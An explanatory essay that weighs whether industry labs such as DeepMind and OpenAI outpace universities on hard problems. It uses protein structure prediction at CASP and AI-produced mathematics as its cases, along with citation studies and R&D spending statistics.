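# Do Industry Labs Outpace Universities on Hard Scientific Problems, and Why?

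## What is being compared, and what would count as outpacing?

Universities and companies both do basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in view. In biology, the balance between them became a pressing question in December 2018 at CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups try to predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, entered for the first time and finished well ahead of every academic group. In the essay *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi (2018), an academic who had also competed, described the resulting worry that perhaps "the best research will from here on out get done in industrial labs". He did not know whether this would happen, but thought some version of it was possible.

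Eight years later, mathematicians had reason to ask the same question. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), at least three of the results were at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

No evidence could settle AlQuraishi's question as he put it, because "best" has no defined measure. A testable version is that industry labs now get results sooner, more often or more cheaply than academic groups do on hard scientific problems that people in the field already thought important. The importance of the problems has to be judged before anyone solves them, because a list made afterwards will consist of problems that somebody solved and advertised.

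### The two kinds of laboratory

An academic group is a university research team led by one professor. Grants pay for most of the work, and students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorate) do most of it. They leave after a few years, as intended, because training them is a large part of the group's purpose. Students need papers to get a post, and junior professors need them to get tenure, a permanent post that a university usually grants or refuses after about six years based on published work.

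An industry lab is a research group that a company funds from its own budget and whose work is chosen by managers. Its staff are salaried and usually include software engineers. AlQuraishi found that university groups have almost no such engineers, at least at competitive pay. After DeepMind won the protein contest again in 2020, AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, described professionals who stay in the same job for years, do little administration and work toward one shared goal. DeepMind's summary of its method listed 18 joint first authors, a way of sharing credit that he called wholly foreign to academia.

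Managers at an industry lab can take researchers off a problem as well as put them on it. A university has no comparable power over what a tenured professor works on. DeepMind, for example, has since dissolved the team behind AlphaFold, its protein program. Some members left, and others moved to different Google projects or to a sister company that develops drugs, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (August 2026). Two of the researchers had gone to an internal group trying to catch up with rivals at AI coding, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

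Industry labs and universities each vary widely, and being a company was not enough to give a lab whatever advantage DeepMind had. Drug companies also have industry labs, and in 2018 AlQuraishi criticized them more harshly than he did universities. He said protein structure matters far more to their business than to Alphabet's, yet they had spent almost nothing on predicting it.

### Models, compute, agents and tokens

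Most of the cases involve AI, so a few terms need defining. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means running the model on examples and repeatedly adjusting those numbers to bring its outputs closer to the right ones. AlphaFold trained on about 150,000 measured protein structures, according to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Compute is the amount of computer processing needed to train a model or to run it once trained. According to AlQuraishi, the 2020 version of AlphaFold trained on roughly 128 of Google's specialised AI chips for several weeks, which is a lot by academic standards.

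A language model handles text in tokens, units of roughly a short word each, and companies price its use by the token. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom gave a fairly simple agent a command line, a text editor, algebra software, a readout of its remaining time and tokens, and an unsolved problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. The agent worked until it had a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, or reached a limit of $300 or 72 hours. On 68 such problems, the best of five models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%, and the other four scored zero.

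### Three meanings of "outpace"

The simplest meaning of outpacing is reaching a given result first. It is also the easiest to check, since it requires only comparing dates. Science's priority rule already uses this standard, crediting a discovery to whoever publishes it first. But solving one problem first is weak evidence about who will solve the next one first.

Deciding who produces a larger share of a field's important results requires deciding which results are important. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) sorted AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by where their authors worked. Academic teams published most of the papers, and in recent years their papers were also more novel, as measured by how unusual a mix of earlier work they cited. Papers from company teams were more likely to be very highly cited.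 Liang and colleagues also looked at well-known language and vision models that were state of the art when released, and for 2022 they counted 25 from companies and 2 from universities. Whether industry seems to be outpacing universities therefore depends on whether the reader thinks AI advances through record-setting systems or through unusual combinations of ideas.

Outpacing could also mean producing more per person or per dollar. A government deciding where to put research money would most like to know this, but the data on it are the worst. By headcount, DeepMind's 2018 result looks extraordinary, because about ten researchers beat dozens of academic groups whose members, AlQuraishi guessed, numbered in the low hundreds. But headcount leaves out the computer chips. It also leaves out education the company did not pay for. Most industry researchers trained at universities first, as Liang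 and colleagues point out.

These meanings can give opposite answers, as an invented example shows. A company puts 50 people and $100 million into one problem and solves it in March. Ten academic groups, with 100 people and $20 million between them, solve the same problem in September, and by the end of the year they have also solved four others of about the same importance. The company was first, but it has one original result for its $100 million. Even if their September solution counts for nothing, the academics have four results for $5 million each, and twice as many per person as the company. A six-month lead might be worth the extra money for a vaccine, but probably not for a theorem.

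The available cost figures tend to be incomplete. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average result in the October release at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert that, "very very roughly", to between $100 and $1,000. But the model solved only 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each solved problem cost about eleven times as much, or between $1,000 and $11,000. That is still much less than a postdoc's annual salary, but it excludes the cost of training the model and the pay of the people who built it, which are the large costs in a comparison between two kinds of laboratory.

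### Resources, incentives and selection

If industry labs do lead in at least one of these senses, the obvious explanation is resources, meaning compute, engineers and pay. If resources explain most of the lead, it should be widest where compute matters most, and academic groups should close the gap when compute gets cheaper or when they get as much of it as industry labs have. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement in 2018 came from simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering. But he also doubted that the team would have found the simple ideas without the people and machines to try many others quickly, so his estimate doesn't cleanly separate ideas from resources.

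Others blame incentives. Academics build careers on individual credit, which gives them reasons to work in small teams, guard their results and choose projects that a student can finish before leaving. On this view, a university group with DeepMind's budget would still lose on problems that need many people to work together for years. AlQuraishi thought that two of the academic groups in 2018, Jinbo Xu's and the Zhang group, between them knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold, but they worked separately and largely in secret, so nobody combined what they knew. This is speculation, but if he is right, the academics lacked more than money. A lack of resources also does not easily explain why the drug companies, which could have paid for the work, chose not to.

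Selection is a less flattering explanation, in which companies choose problems they can win and then publicise the wins. There is good evidence that they choose problems this way. Hassabis lists three things that DeepMind looks for in a problem: a space of possible answers too large to search by brute force, enough data (or a simulator) to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to optimise. Protein structure had all three. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, told Scientific American that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could show clearly whether it had succeeded.

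There is also decent evidence for the role of publicity. AlQuraishi noted that academic groups improved about as much between the 2014 and 2016 contests as DeepMind did in 2018, but hardly anyone outside the field heard about it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complains that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the human help and the compute. Adamczewski and Bloom call the result a numerator without a denominator. OpenAI did supply a denominator in October, which gives a success rate of about 9%.

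If selection explains most of the lead, the lead should shrink on a list of problems that outsiders fix in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 problems are such a list, and the score on it was only 3%. But that score is for single models on a $300 allowance, with no credit for a correct argument that the model failed to put into Lean. A company that devoted all its resources to the same list might do much better.

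Choosing problems well is a skill, and solving a well-chosen problem still counts as success, but it is hard to generalise from that success to other problems. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind's way of working was great for answering questions but poor for asking them, and that in most of biology the interesting part is finding the right question. The three explanations can also all be partly true, and they are hard to separate. For example, a company that picks problems where compute is decisive has used selection to make its resources an advantage.

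### Who gets the credit

Any count needs a rule for classifying researchers who work in both industry and universities. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of large technology companies in language research, labeled people with both a university post and a company post "DUAL". Liang and colleagues counted such people as academics when they were the first or last author of a paper by a mixed team. This affected 1,277 of 29,131 papers, and leaving those papers out did not change the findings.

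Mixed teams are a much bigger problem than people with two jobs. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 natural language processing papers. Of these, 27.65% count as industrial if one company author is enough, but only 2.68% do if every author must work for a company.

Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, defend the looser rule because one company author probably gives the whole team access to the company's resources. In their sample of 100 papers, going by the majority of authors instead made little difference. Estimates based on largely the same archive can still differ widely. For 2022, Bosten and Kleinberg put the industry share at 36%, while Aitken and colleagues, relying on the count in *The Elephant in the Room*, give 13.3%. The difference must come from which papers each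 team included and how it identified companies.

Crediting only the last step also distorts the comparison. A tally of who solved protein structure prediction would list only DeepMind, even though structural biologists spent thirty to forty years, and a great deal of money on equipment, measuring the 150,000 proteins that AlphaFold learned from, and academic groups had worked out the general approach over the seven years or so before 2018.

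The same issue has caused open disputes in mathematics. When OpenAI announced ten AI-generated results in August 2026, it said nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Howlett reports, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that mathematicians then traced a central argument about packing balls in high dimensions to a 2016 paper, and the key step of a group theory result to ideas from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI corrected its statement. Francesco Fournier-Facio, one of the critics, thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper itself, and blamed the publicity.

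The distortion can also favour universities. Of the 100 language papers that Aitken and colleagues examined, 87 used at least one pretrained model, and companies produce nearly all such models. Of the 50 papers with only academic authors, 43 relied on a pretrained model, yet a count by authorship credits all 43 to universities alone.

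## How much of the leading research now comes from companies?

In AI, companies make nearly all of the models that experts list as important. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (92%), universities made one on their own, companies and universities made five together, and other kinds of organisation made two.

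The list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that picks the models by hand. A model can qualify by improving on the state of the art, being historically significant or being highly cited. Size isn't a criterion, but setting a record now usually takes a lot of compute, so the list leans toward large models, which universities can least afford to build.

Epoch AI chose to count a model as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from companies and at least 30% from universities, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). A model with eight company authors and two professors would presumably count as industry work alone. The 2026 figures, last updated in June, are still incomplete.

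The university count for 2025 may also rise, because academic work often takes years to gain recognition. The investment firm BOND (2025) reprinted a similar warning that an earlier count of zero university models for 2023 meant only that Epoch AI had not identified any as notable. Late recognition could add a few university models to the 2025 list, but it would take dozens to substantially change the balance between companies and universities.

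### The shift to company models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers about 650 notable models and identifies those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. University teams built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, company teams working alone built about 81%.

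Besiroglu and colleagues tried to remove one bias toward industry. They dropped models that had qualified as notable only through wide use or prominent deployment, since companies have customers to deploy a model to and universities mostly don't. One of their examples of such a model is AlphaFold 2, which is odd because it won the 2020 protein contest and so had an obvious claim to be state of the art. A hand-made list depends a lot on who labels the models. Still, they found the fall from 65% to 10% after applying the stricter rule.

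The gap was wider among the largest models. Of the 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest university-led model that learned from unlabelled data, as language models do, was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Training it took less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

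Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* summarises a 2023 paper in *Science* in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported similar findings. The largest models of any given year came from companies 96% of the time. Companies, alone or with universities, also had the leading model on standard AI tests 91% of the time. In 2021, company image-recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones, but this may not hold for other kinds of AI.

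These studies agree partly because they all rely at least in part on Epoch AI's database or earlier versions of it, as does the count of record-setting models by Liang and colleagues. They therefore don't independently confirm one another. A different database would probably give different percentages, but it is hard to imagine one that would reverse a result of 87 to one.

### Papers, citations and novelty

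A company can release more models without making more discoveries. OpenAI alone released 19 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and a new version of an existing product can qualify as notable by setting a record. Universities do much better when papers are counted, producing 68% of AI papers in 2024, compared with 12% from government institutions and 11.5% from companies. These figures come from Stanford HAI and exclude papers whose authors' employers were unknown.

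Universities have kept less of their share in topics that need a lot of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers in 25 subfields for words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the use of such words in a subfield was associated with a fall of about 1.7% in the share of papers by university-only teams, and about 2.8% in language modelling. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that academics are moving to problems that need less compute.

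Counting papers gives minor and major ones equal weight, so researchers usually compare citations instead. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites an estimate that AI papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as other AI papers. Liang and colleagues counted each paper's citations in the five years after publication and identified the most-cited tenth of each year's papers. Among papers from 2015, those by company-only teams were 74% more likely to be in the top tenth than those by university-only teams.

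They also calculated a disruption score, which runs from -1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests it has made that work obsolete. Company papers scored 42% higher on average.

University papers scored higher on novelty than company papers. To measure novelty, Liang and colleagues looked at every pair of journals or conferences cited together in a paper. They compared how often each pair occurred across the field with how often it would occur if references were random. A paper counts as novel if its most unusual pairs are very rare by this comparison. In 2020 the median university paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper.

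Their examples illustrate what kinds of papers score highly on each measure. One of the highly cited papers introduced Adam, a method people constantly use to train neural networks. One of the highly novel papers applied a known kind of statistics to uncertain labels on chest X-rays. Researchers cite Adam mostly because they have used it, so citation counts favour usable tools, which companies produce in large numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues found that after Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

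The novelty score has a different weakness. It depends entirely on the reference list, so a company paper that introduced a new kind of neural network but cited only the usual AI conferences would score as conventional.

Company teams might attract more citations because they are larger or have better-known authors, so Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, the authors' experience and citation record, the year and the subfield. Based on their published coefficients, these adjustments remove about 30% of the difference in citations between company and university teams, and about 20% of the difference in novelty. Company teams also cite one another more than expected, which raises their citation counts somewhat.

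Teams that mixed company and academic researchers mostly didn't combine the strengths of both. Their papers resembled those of whichever side supplied the first and last authors. When both were company researchers, the papers were highly cited and conventional, and when both were academics, the papers were more novel but had fewer citations.

Earlier studies of other sciences found that very novel papers gain citations slowly at first, then catch up with or overtake other papers, but university AI papers did not catch up. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI moves so fast that papers overlooked early become obsolete, or that these papers influence later work indirectly, through other papers that are then cited. Many of the unusual combinations may also not have been very useful, and citation data can't show which explanation is right.

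Their papers end in 2020, and the newest citation figures suggest the opposite trend. According to Stanford HAI, company-only teams wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 19 of those of 2022, but only six of those of 2024. Universities wrote the most in every year. The 2024 list will change as citations accumulate, and papers by mixed teams are counted separately. Google had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, more than the company-only total, so at least one must have been by a mixed team.

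Company models kept setting records over the same years, so the decline probably came from companies publishing less of their work, not from worse research. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came out without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters or the amount of training data for several of their largest models.

Companies were already less open than universities several years ago. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at 94 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that presented new models. They estimated that university-only teams released their code 81% of the time, and their results imply about 49% for company-only teams. If companies now withhold their best work more often than they did then, citation counts will increasingly understate their contribution to research.

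### Science as a whole

AI is unusual in how its research is split between universities and companies. Eastwood reports that pharmaceutical research is split about evenly between the two, and Thompson says that universities look for new drug targets while companies run the clinical trials. The United States has some of the most detailed statistics for science in general.

The United States spent an estimated $993 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2024, including $145 billion on basic research, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, a summary from the government's science statistics office (NCSES). Companies have outspent the federal government on R&D since the 1980s, according to a National Science Foundation announcement. They now fund 75% of the total and carry out 77%. Most of this money goes to developing products. Only 6% of company R&D in 2023 was basic research,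 according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*.

But 6% of such a large budget is still a lot of money. Companies funded 34% of American basic research in 2024, not far behind the federal government's 40%. According to the university association AAU, 99% of company research money is spent within the business sector. Companies therefore carry out roughly a third of the country's basic research, while universities carry out about half. Universities spent $117.7 billion on research and development in fiscal 2024, and 63% of it, or about $74 billion, went to basic research, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *New Report Details Higher Education Science R&D Spending*.

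These shares depend on how companies classify their own spending. NCSES reports that in the survey for 2023, some companies removed costs that had never met the definition of research and development, which noticeably lowered the national total. Companies could also understate their basic research, since one that solves a basic problem while developing a product may well record the work as development.

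Companies' share of scientific papers is much smaller than their share of the money, although the sector figures are old. In 2016, companies produced about 6% of American science and engineering articles and universities about 75%, according to totals in the National Science Board's *Share of U.S. S&E articles, by sector and field* (2018). In the same table, the company share was about 11% in computer science and under 3% in mathematics, where companies published only about 220 articles. OpenAI's October 2026 release alone covered more open problems than that.

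The 6% figure divides the credit for joint papers. Counting every paper with at least one company author roughly doubles the 2016 total, from 24,565 to 50,889, according to the National Science Board's *U.S. business-sector publications with other U.S. sectors and foreign institutions* (2018). About half of those 50,889 papers also had a university author. The same count for 2006 was 57,340, according to the Board's *Shares of U.S. sector publications coauthored with other U.S. sectors* (2018). By this count, company publishing fell by about 11% over the decade, while the share of company papers written with universities rose.

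Companies account for a third of basic research spending but only 6% of papers, a large mismatch even allowing for the different years. They may spend more per paper or apply the label "basic" generously. They also leave a good deal of research unpublished. Liang and colleagues note that companies in some fields avoid publishing because it creates intellectual property problems. Spending surveys include this unpublished work, unlike paper counts, but neither can show whether it produced any discoveries.

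Patent citations roughly indicate which published research inventors find useful. The National Science Board found that American patents issued in 2024 contained about 642,000 citations to scientific articles. US academics had written 29% of the cited articles and US companies 7%. If universities still publish about twelve times as many papers as companies, as they did in 2016, the average company paper gets about three times as many patent citations as the average university paper. This may be partly because companies cite their own research, since businesses receive 85% of patents granted to American owners.

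## How did a company win at protein structure prediction?

Total paper counts and spending can't explain why a particular laboratory solved a particular problem. Protein structure prediction is an unusually good case for studying this question because DeepMind and its academic rivals worked on the same proteins at the same time, and the judges scored the results without knowing whose they were.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Work in the 1970s showed that the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, fixes the shape, so in principle a computer could predict the shape from the sequence. That would save a lot of labour, because laboratories can read a sequence quickly but need months or years to measure a shape. By 2021 there were about 200 million known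 sequences and only about 180,000 measured structures, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021). Yang Zhang led the group that came second to DeepMind in 2018.

One approach is to simulate the forces between the atoms until the chain settles. In 1998 two researchers did this for a fragment of 36 amino acids, but it took two months on a supercomputer and the result was still off by 4.5 ångströms. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) Another approach is to find a protein with a similar sequence whose structure somebody has already measured, and copy that structure. This works well when at least half the amino acids match, but accuracy drops sharply when fewer than 30% do. DeepMind became known for predicting the structures of proteins with no recognisable relative to copy.

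### CASP and its score

The first CASP took place in 1994. The organisers give entrants only the sequences of proteins whose structures are unpublished. Research groups have three weeks to send in predictions, or 72 hours for automatic servers. In 2018, 98 groups from 21 countries sent in more than 57,000 predictions, according to the organisers' own summary, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019). The organisers look for difficult proteins, so a CASP target is usually harder to predict than a recently measured structure picked at random, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out.

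The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions, then average the four percentages, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. A prediction with 30% of the atoms within 1 Å, 50% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 65.

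A random structure scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50, the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75, many of the finer details are too. The score is fairly lenient, since an atom 7 Å out of place still earns some credit. Designing a drug requires accuracy of about 1 Å around where it binds.

### What academic groups had worked out by 2018

The methods that finally worked get information about a protein's shape from evolution. They first search databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and line up the sequences so that each column holds the amino acids found at the same position. Early versions needed at least several hundred suitable sequences.

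The next step is to look for columns that change together. Suppose a positively charged amino acid sits beside a negatively charged one in the folded protein, and their attraction helps hold the shape. If a mutation flips one charge, the protein may no longer fold properly unless another mutation flips the other. Over evolutionary time, the two positions will tend to change as a pair, even if they are far apart along the chain. Positions that co-evolve are therefore probably in contact, which usually means within 8 Å of each other.

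Researchers tried this in the 1990s with poor results, partly because two positions can appear to change together without touching. If position A touches B, and B touches C, then A and C will also seem to change together. The solution was a statistical model that analyzes all the pairs at once to identify which direct links would explain the whole pattern. In *AlphaFold at CASP13*, a peer-reviewed letter based on his essay, AlQuraishi (2019) traces the basic method to 1999. Its inventors could test it only in simulation because too few sequences were available. Several groups got such methods to work on real proteins after about another decade of DNA sequencing.

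Deep neural networks came next. In 2017 Jinbo Xu's group published a method that treated the table of all possible pairs as an image, with one pixel per pair. A network with about 60 layers, of a type developed for computer vision, labelled each pixel as a contact or not. Earlier networks had used only a small window around each pair, whereas Xu's could use the whole image.

For years, only about 20% of the contacts that the best groups at CASP predicted most confidently were right. The figure rose to 47% in 2016, mainly because of the better statistics, and to 70% in 2018, because of deep learning. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that several groups did about equally well in 2018.

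Contact prediction gives only a yes-or-no answer for each pair of amino acids. A few weeks before the 2018 results came out, Xu published a version that predicted the probability of different distances, such as a 10% chance that two amino acids were between 4 and 4.5 Å apart. He used the average and spread of each prediction to set upper and lower limits on the distance, and a standard program then searched for a shape that fit them. According to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, some entrants expected Xu to win.

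### AlphaFold in 2018

DeepMind's first AlphaFold also used aligned sequences and a network borrowed from image recognition to predict distances, and AlQuraishi thought the two teams had reached that idea independently. The network gave a probability to each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 Å for every pair of amino acids, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* describes. Xu had boiled these probabilities down to limits, but DeepMind kept all of them and turned them into an energy function, a formula that gives any proposed shape a number, with lower numbers for more plausible shapes. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, give the details. In simplified form, the main part is:

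V(shape) = −Σ log [ P(d | sequence, alignment) / P(d | length) ]

Here d is the distance between two amino acids in the proposed shape, and the sum runs over all pairs. The numerator is the probability the network gives that distance. The denominator is the probability a smaller network gives it without seeing the sequence, so a shape gets no credit for distances that are common in all proteins. Suppose the main network gives one pair a probability of 0.2 of being 6 Å apart and 0.002 of being 15 Å apart. Ignoring the denominator, the pair adds 1.6 to the shape's energy if the shape places them 6 Å apart and 6.2 if it places them 15 Å apart.

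The raw probabilities come in steps, so DeepMind fitted a smooth curve through them. This lets a computer calculate which small change to the shape will lower the energy fastest. Gradient descent means making that change, recalculating and repeating. AlphaFold started from a rough guess at the angles along the chain and usually settled after a few hundred repetitions. It restarted many times from slightly altered shapes and kept the result with the lowest energy. DeepMind also added two terms to the energy, one for the angles and one that stops atoms from overlapping.

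The most successful earlier programs assembled shapes from short fragments of known proteins, making thousands of random changes and keeping those that helped. DeepMind began the same way and discovered only halfway through the contest that plain gradient descent was enough.

AlphaFold's predictions were a good match for 24 of 43 hard protein segments, compared with 14 for the next-best group. A good match had a TM score of at least 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures similarity in overall shape. But Zhang's group came first on proteins that had a relative with a known structure to use as a template. AlphaFold ranked fourth on these, counting only each group's first-choice prediction.

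To judge how unusual this was, AlQuraishi calculated how much the mean GDT_TS on the hard proteins had risen per contest between 2012 and 2016. In 2018 Zhang's group improved by almost exactly that amount, and AlphaFold by about 1.8 times as much. He advised taking the comparison with "a mountainful of salt", since it depends on very recent history. Scores had hardly moved in the ten years before 2012, so a longer baseline would make both AlphaFold and Zhang's group look much more exceptional.

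### Ideas and engineering

AlQuraishi estimates that half the gain came from simple ideas and half from engineering. The ideas were to predict distances, to use the full range of probabilities as an energy function, and to correct for distances that are common everywhere. The engineering produced a network that was hundreds of layers deep, could relate distant parts of the chain, and used memory-saving tricks that allowed longer training. DeepMind was also good at searching through the network's many possible settings. AlQuraishi says that these techniques were familiar in AI but that nobody had yet applied them to protein structure.

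AlQuraishi made the estimate within days of the contest, before DeepMind had published its method, and later tests support it only loosely. Senior and colleagues removed parts of the energy function to test what each contributed. The average TM score fell from about 0.64 to 0.27 without the distance predictions, but only slightly without the correction for common distances, which AlQuraishi had believed was very important. Senior and colleagues attribute much of AlphaFold's accuracy to the quality of the distance predictions, which suggests that engineering helps explain the win.

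But the network's lead over Xu's was fairly small by one measure. *The whole is greater than its parts* converts AlphaFold's distances into contacts for the 2018 proteins and finds 84.9% of them correct, compared with 82.2% for Xu's entry. This probably understates the difference, because converting distances into contacts discards most of the information in them. Even so, the small gap suggests that DeepMind gained a good deal from how it used the predictions. Splitting the credit equally between the network and the way DeepMind used its predictions is as reasonable a guess as any.

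AlQuraishi also predicted that if half the gain came from simple ideas, academic groups should improve a lot in a short time. They did so before the next contest, when David Baker's group released trRosetta, which outperformed the 2018 AlphaFold with a smaller network.

He thinks Xu and Zhang together might have rivalled AlphaFold because they were strong at different stages. Xu had more informative predictions but a simple program for turning them into a shape, while Zhang had only contacts but a very sophisticated folding program. But DeepMind found that its gradient descent did about as well as its more elaborate fragment method, so a better folding program may not add much once the distances are good enough.

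### AlphaFold 2

For the 2020 contest, DeepMind replaced its winning system with a completely different one, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. In 2018, the network predicted distances, and a separate procedure used them to find the shape. Training could improve the distances, but it didn't use errors in the final shape to correct the network. AlphaFold 2 outputs the positions of the atoms directly, so training can adjust the whole system to make the final structure more accurate.

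The first of AlphaFold 2's two main modules, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for each pair of amino acids. Earlier methods had reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs at the start and then discarded it. The Evoformer keeps the alignment and passes information between the two tables over 48 rounds. Patterns in the alignment suggest which amino acids are close together, and the current estimates for the pairs then affect how the network processes the alignment.

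The Evoformer also uses elementary geometry. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. A system that predicts each distance separately can break this rule and describe an impossible shape. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the triangles it forms with every other amino acid, which pushes the table toward a structure that is possible in three dimensions.

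The second module, the structure module, treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them step by step. The pieces don't have to stay joined in a chain at this stage, so the module can correct every part of the protein at once. The system then feeds its output back in and runs again, for four passes in total.

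DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by the end of April 2018. It then used the trained model to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new model from scratch on a mixture of real and predicted structures. This considerably improved accuracy. Training one model on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 hardware took about a week, plus four days of fine-tuning, and the team trained five models.

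The paper has 34 authors, compared with 19 on the paper about the 2018 system. AlQuraishi's figure of about ten researchers in 2018 presumably left out managers and part-time contributors.

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4, and it had the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next-best group, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. Across all atoms, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that on the hardest targets AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the second-best predictions scored below 60. A score above 80 roughly means that most of the details are right, whereas a score below 60 means that only the overall fold is.

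The scores were so high that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said the unnamed group had either nearly solved the problem or "cheated somehow". One good reason to rule out cheating is that AlphaFold 2 also helped with structures that nobody had yet worked out. Henning Tidow's laboratory had struggled for about two years to determine the structure of a membrane protein from its experimental data, and succeeded within hours using DeepMind's prediction. The story comes from *CASP14* (2020), a blog post by a doctoral student in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group.

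AlphaFold 2 was substantially less accurate when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins. It also predicted only the finished shape, so how a protein folds remained an open question.

### What DeepMind took from public work

The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, held about 170,000 structures at the end of 2020, most of them from publicly funded academic groups. According to the Oxford post, measuring a structure often takes years and costs millions of dollars. The average must be lower, because many entries are variants of the same protein. At an assumed $100,000 each, measuring them all again would cost $17 billion. DeepMind spent several million dollars on computing for AlphaFold 2, including all the experiments during development, according to a guess in the same post. On these very rough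 figures, the data cost thousands of times as much as the computing.

DeepMind also relied on public sequence collections. The largest set it searched covered about 2.2 billion sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater. The team had this set custom-made from public sources and then released it, and several other CASP entrants used it. Jumper and colleagues found that removing either of the two big environmental collections lowered the mean GDT_TS by less than one point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. The programs that built the alignments also came from publicly funded academic projects.

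Some of the academic knowledge came directly from university researchers who worked with the company. David Jones, of University College London and the Francis Crick Institute, co-wrote the 2018 paper. He had developed one of the first co-evolution methods to work on real proteins. A researcher at Seoul National University co-wrote the 2021 paper.

CASP gave DeepMind a precise target and a trustworthy judge. AlQuraishi thought the 2018 results would have been far less convincing anywhere else.

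All this public work was necessary for AlphaFold, but it can't explain why DeepMind won, because the academic groups had the same archive, databases and contest. Growth in the data doesn't explain the timing very well either. The number of known sequences was growing fast, but AlQuraishi pointed out in 2018 that new structures were not arriving at an increasing rate, so waiting for more data would not have solved the problem.

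### Resources, organisation and the choice of problem

At the 2020 meeting, the Baker and Zhang groups said they had trained their models on roughly four graphics processors for a couple of weeks. DeepMind used the equivalent of 100 to 200, or 25 to 50 times as many. Yet the Oxford post estimates that repeating DeepMind's training on rented machines would cost only $25,000 to $200,000, which a well-funded academic group could have afforded. Working out what to train cost more. An experiment that took an academic group a month would take about a day on DeepMind's hardware.

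AlQuraishi's group offers some direct evidence that this mattered. It had spent two years on a technique similar to one he believed DeepMind was using to refine shapes in three dimensions, and he says the heavy computing requirements slowed the group down.

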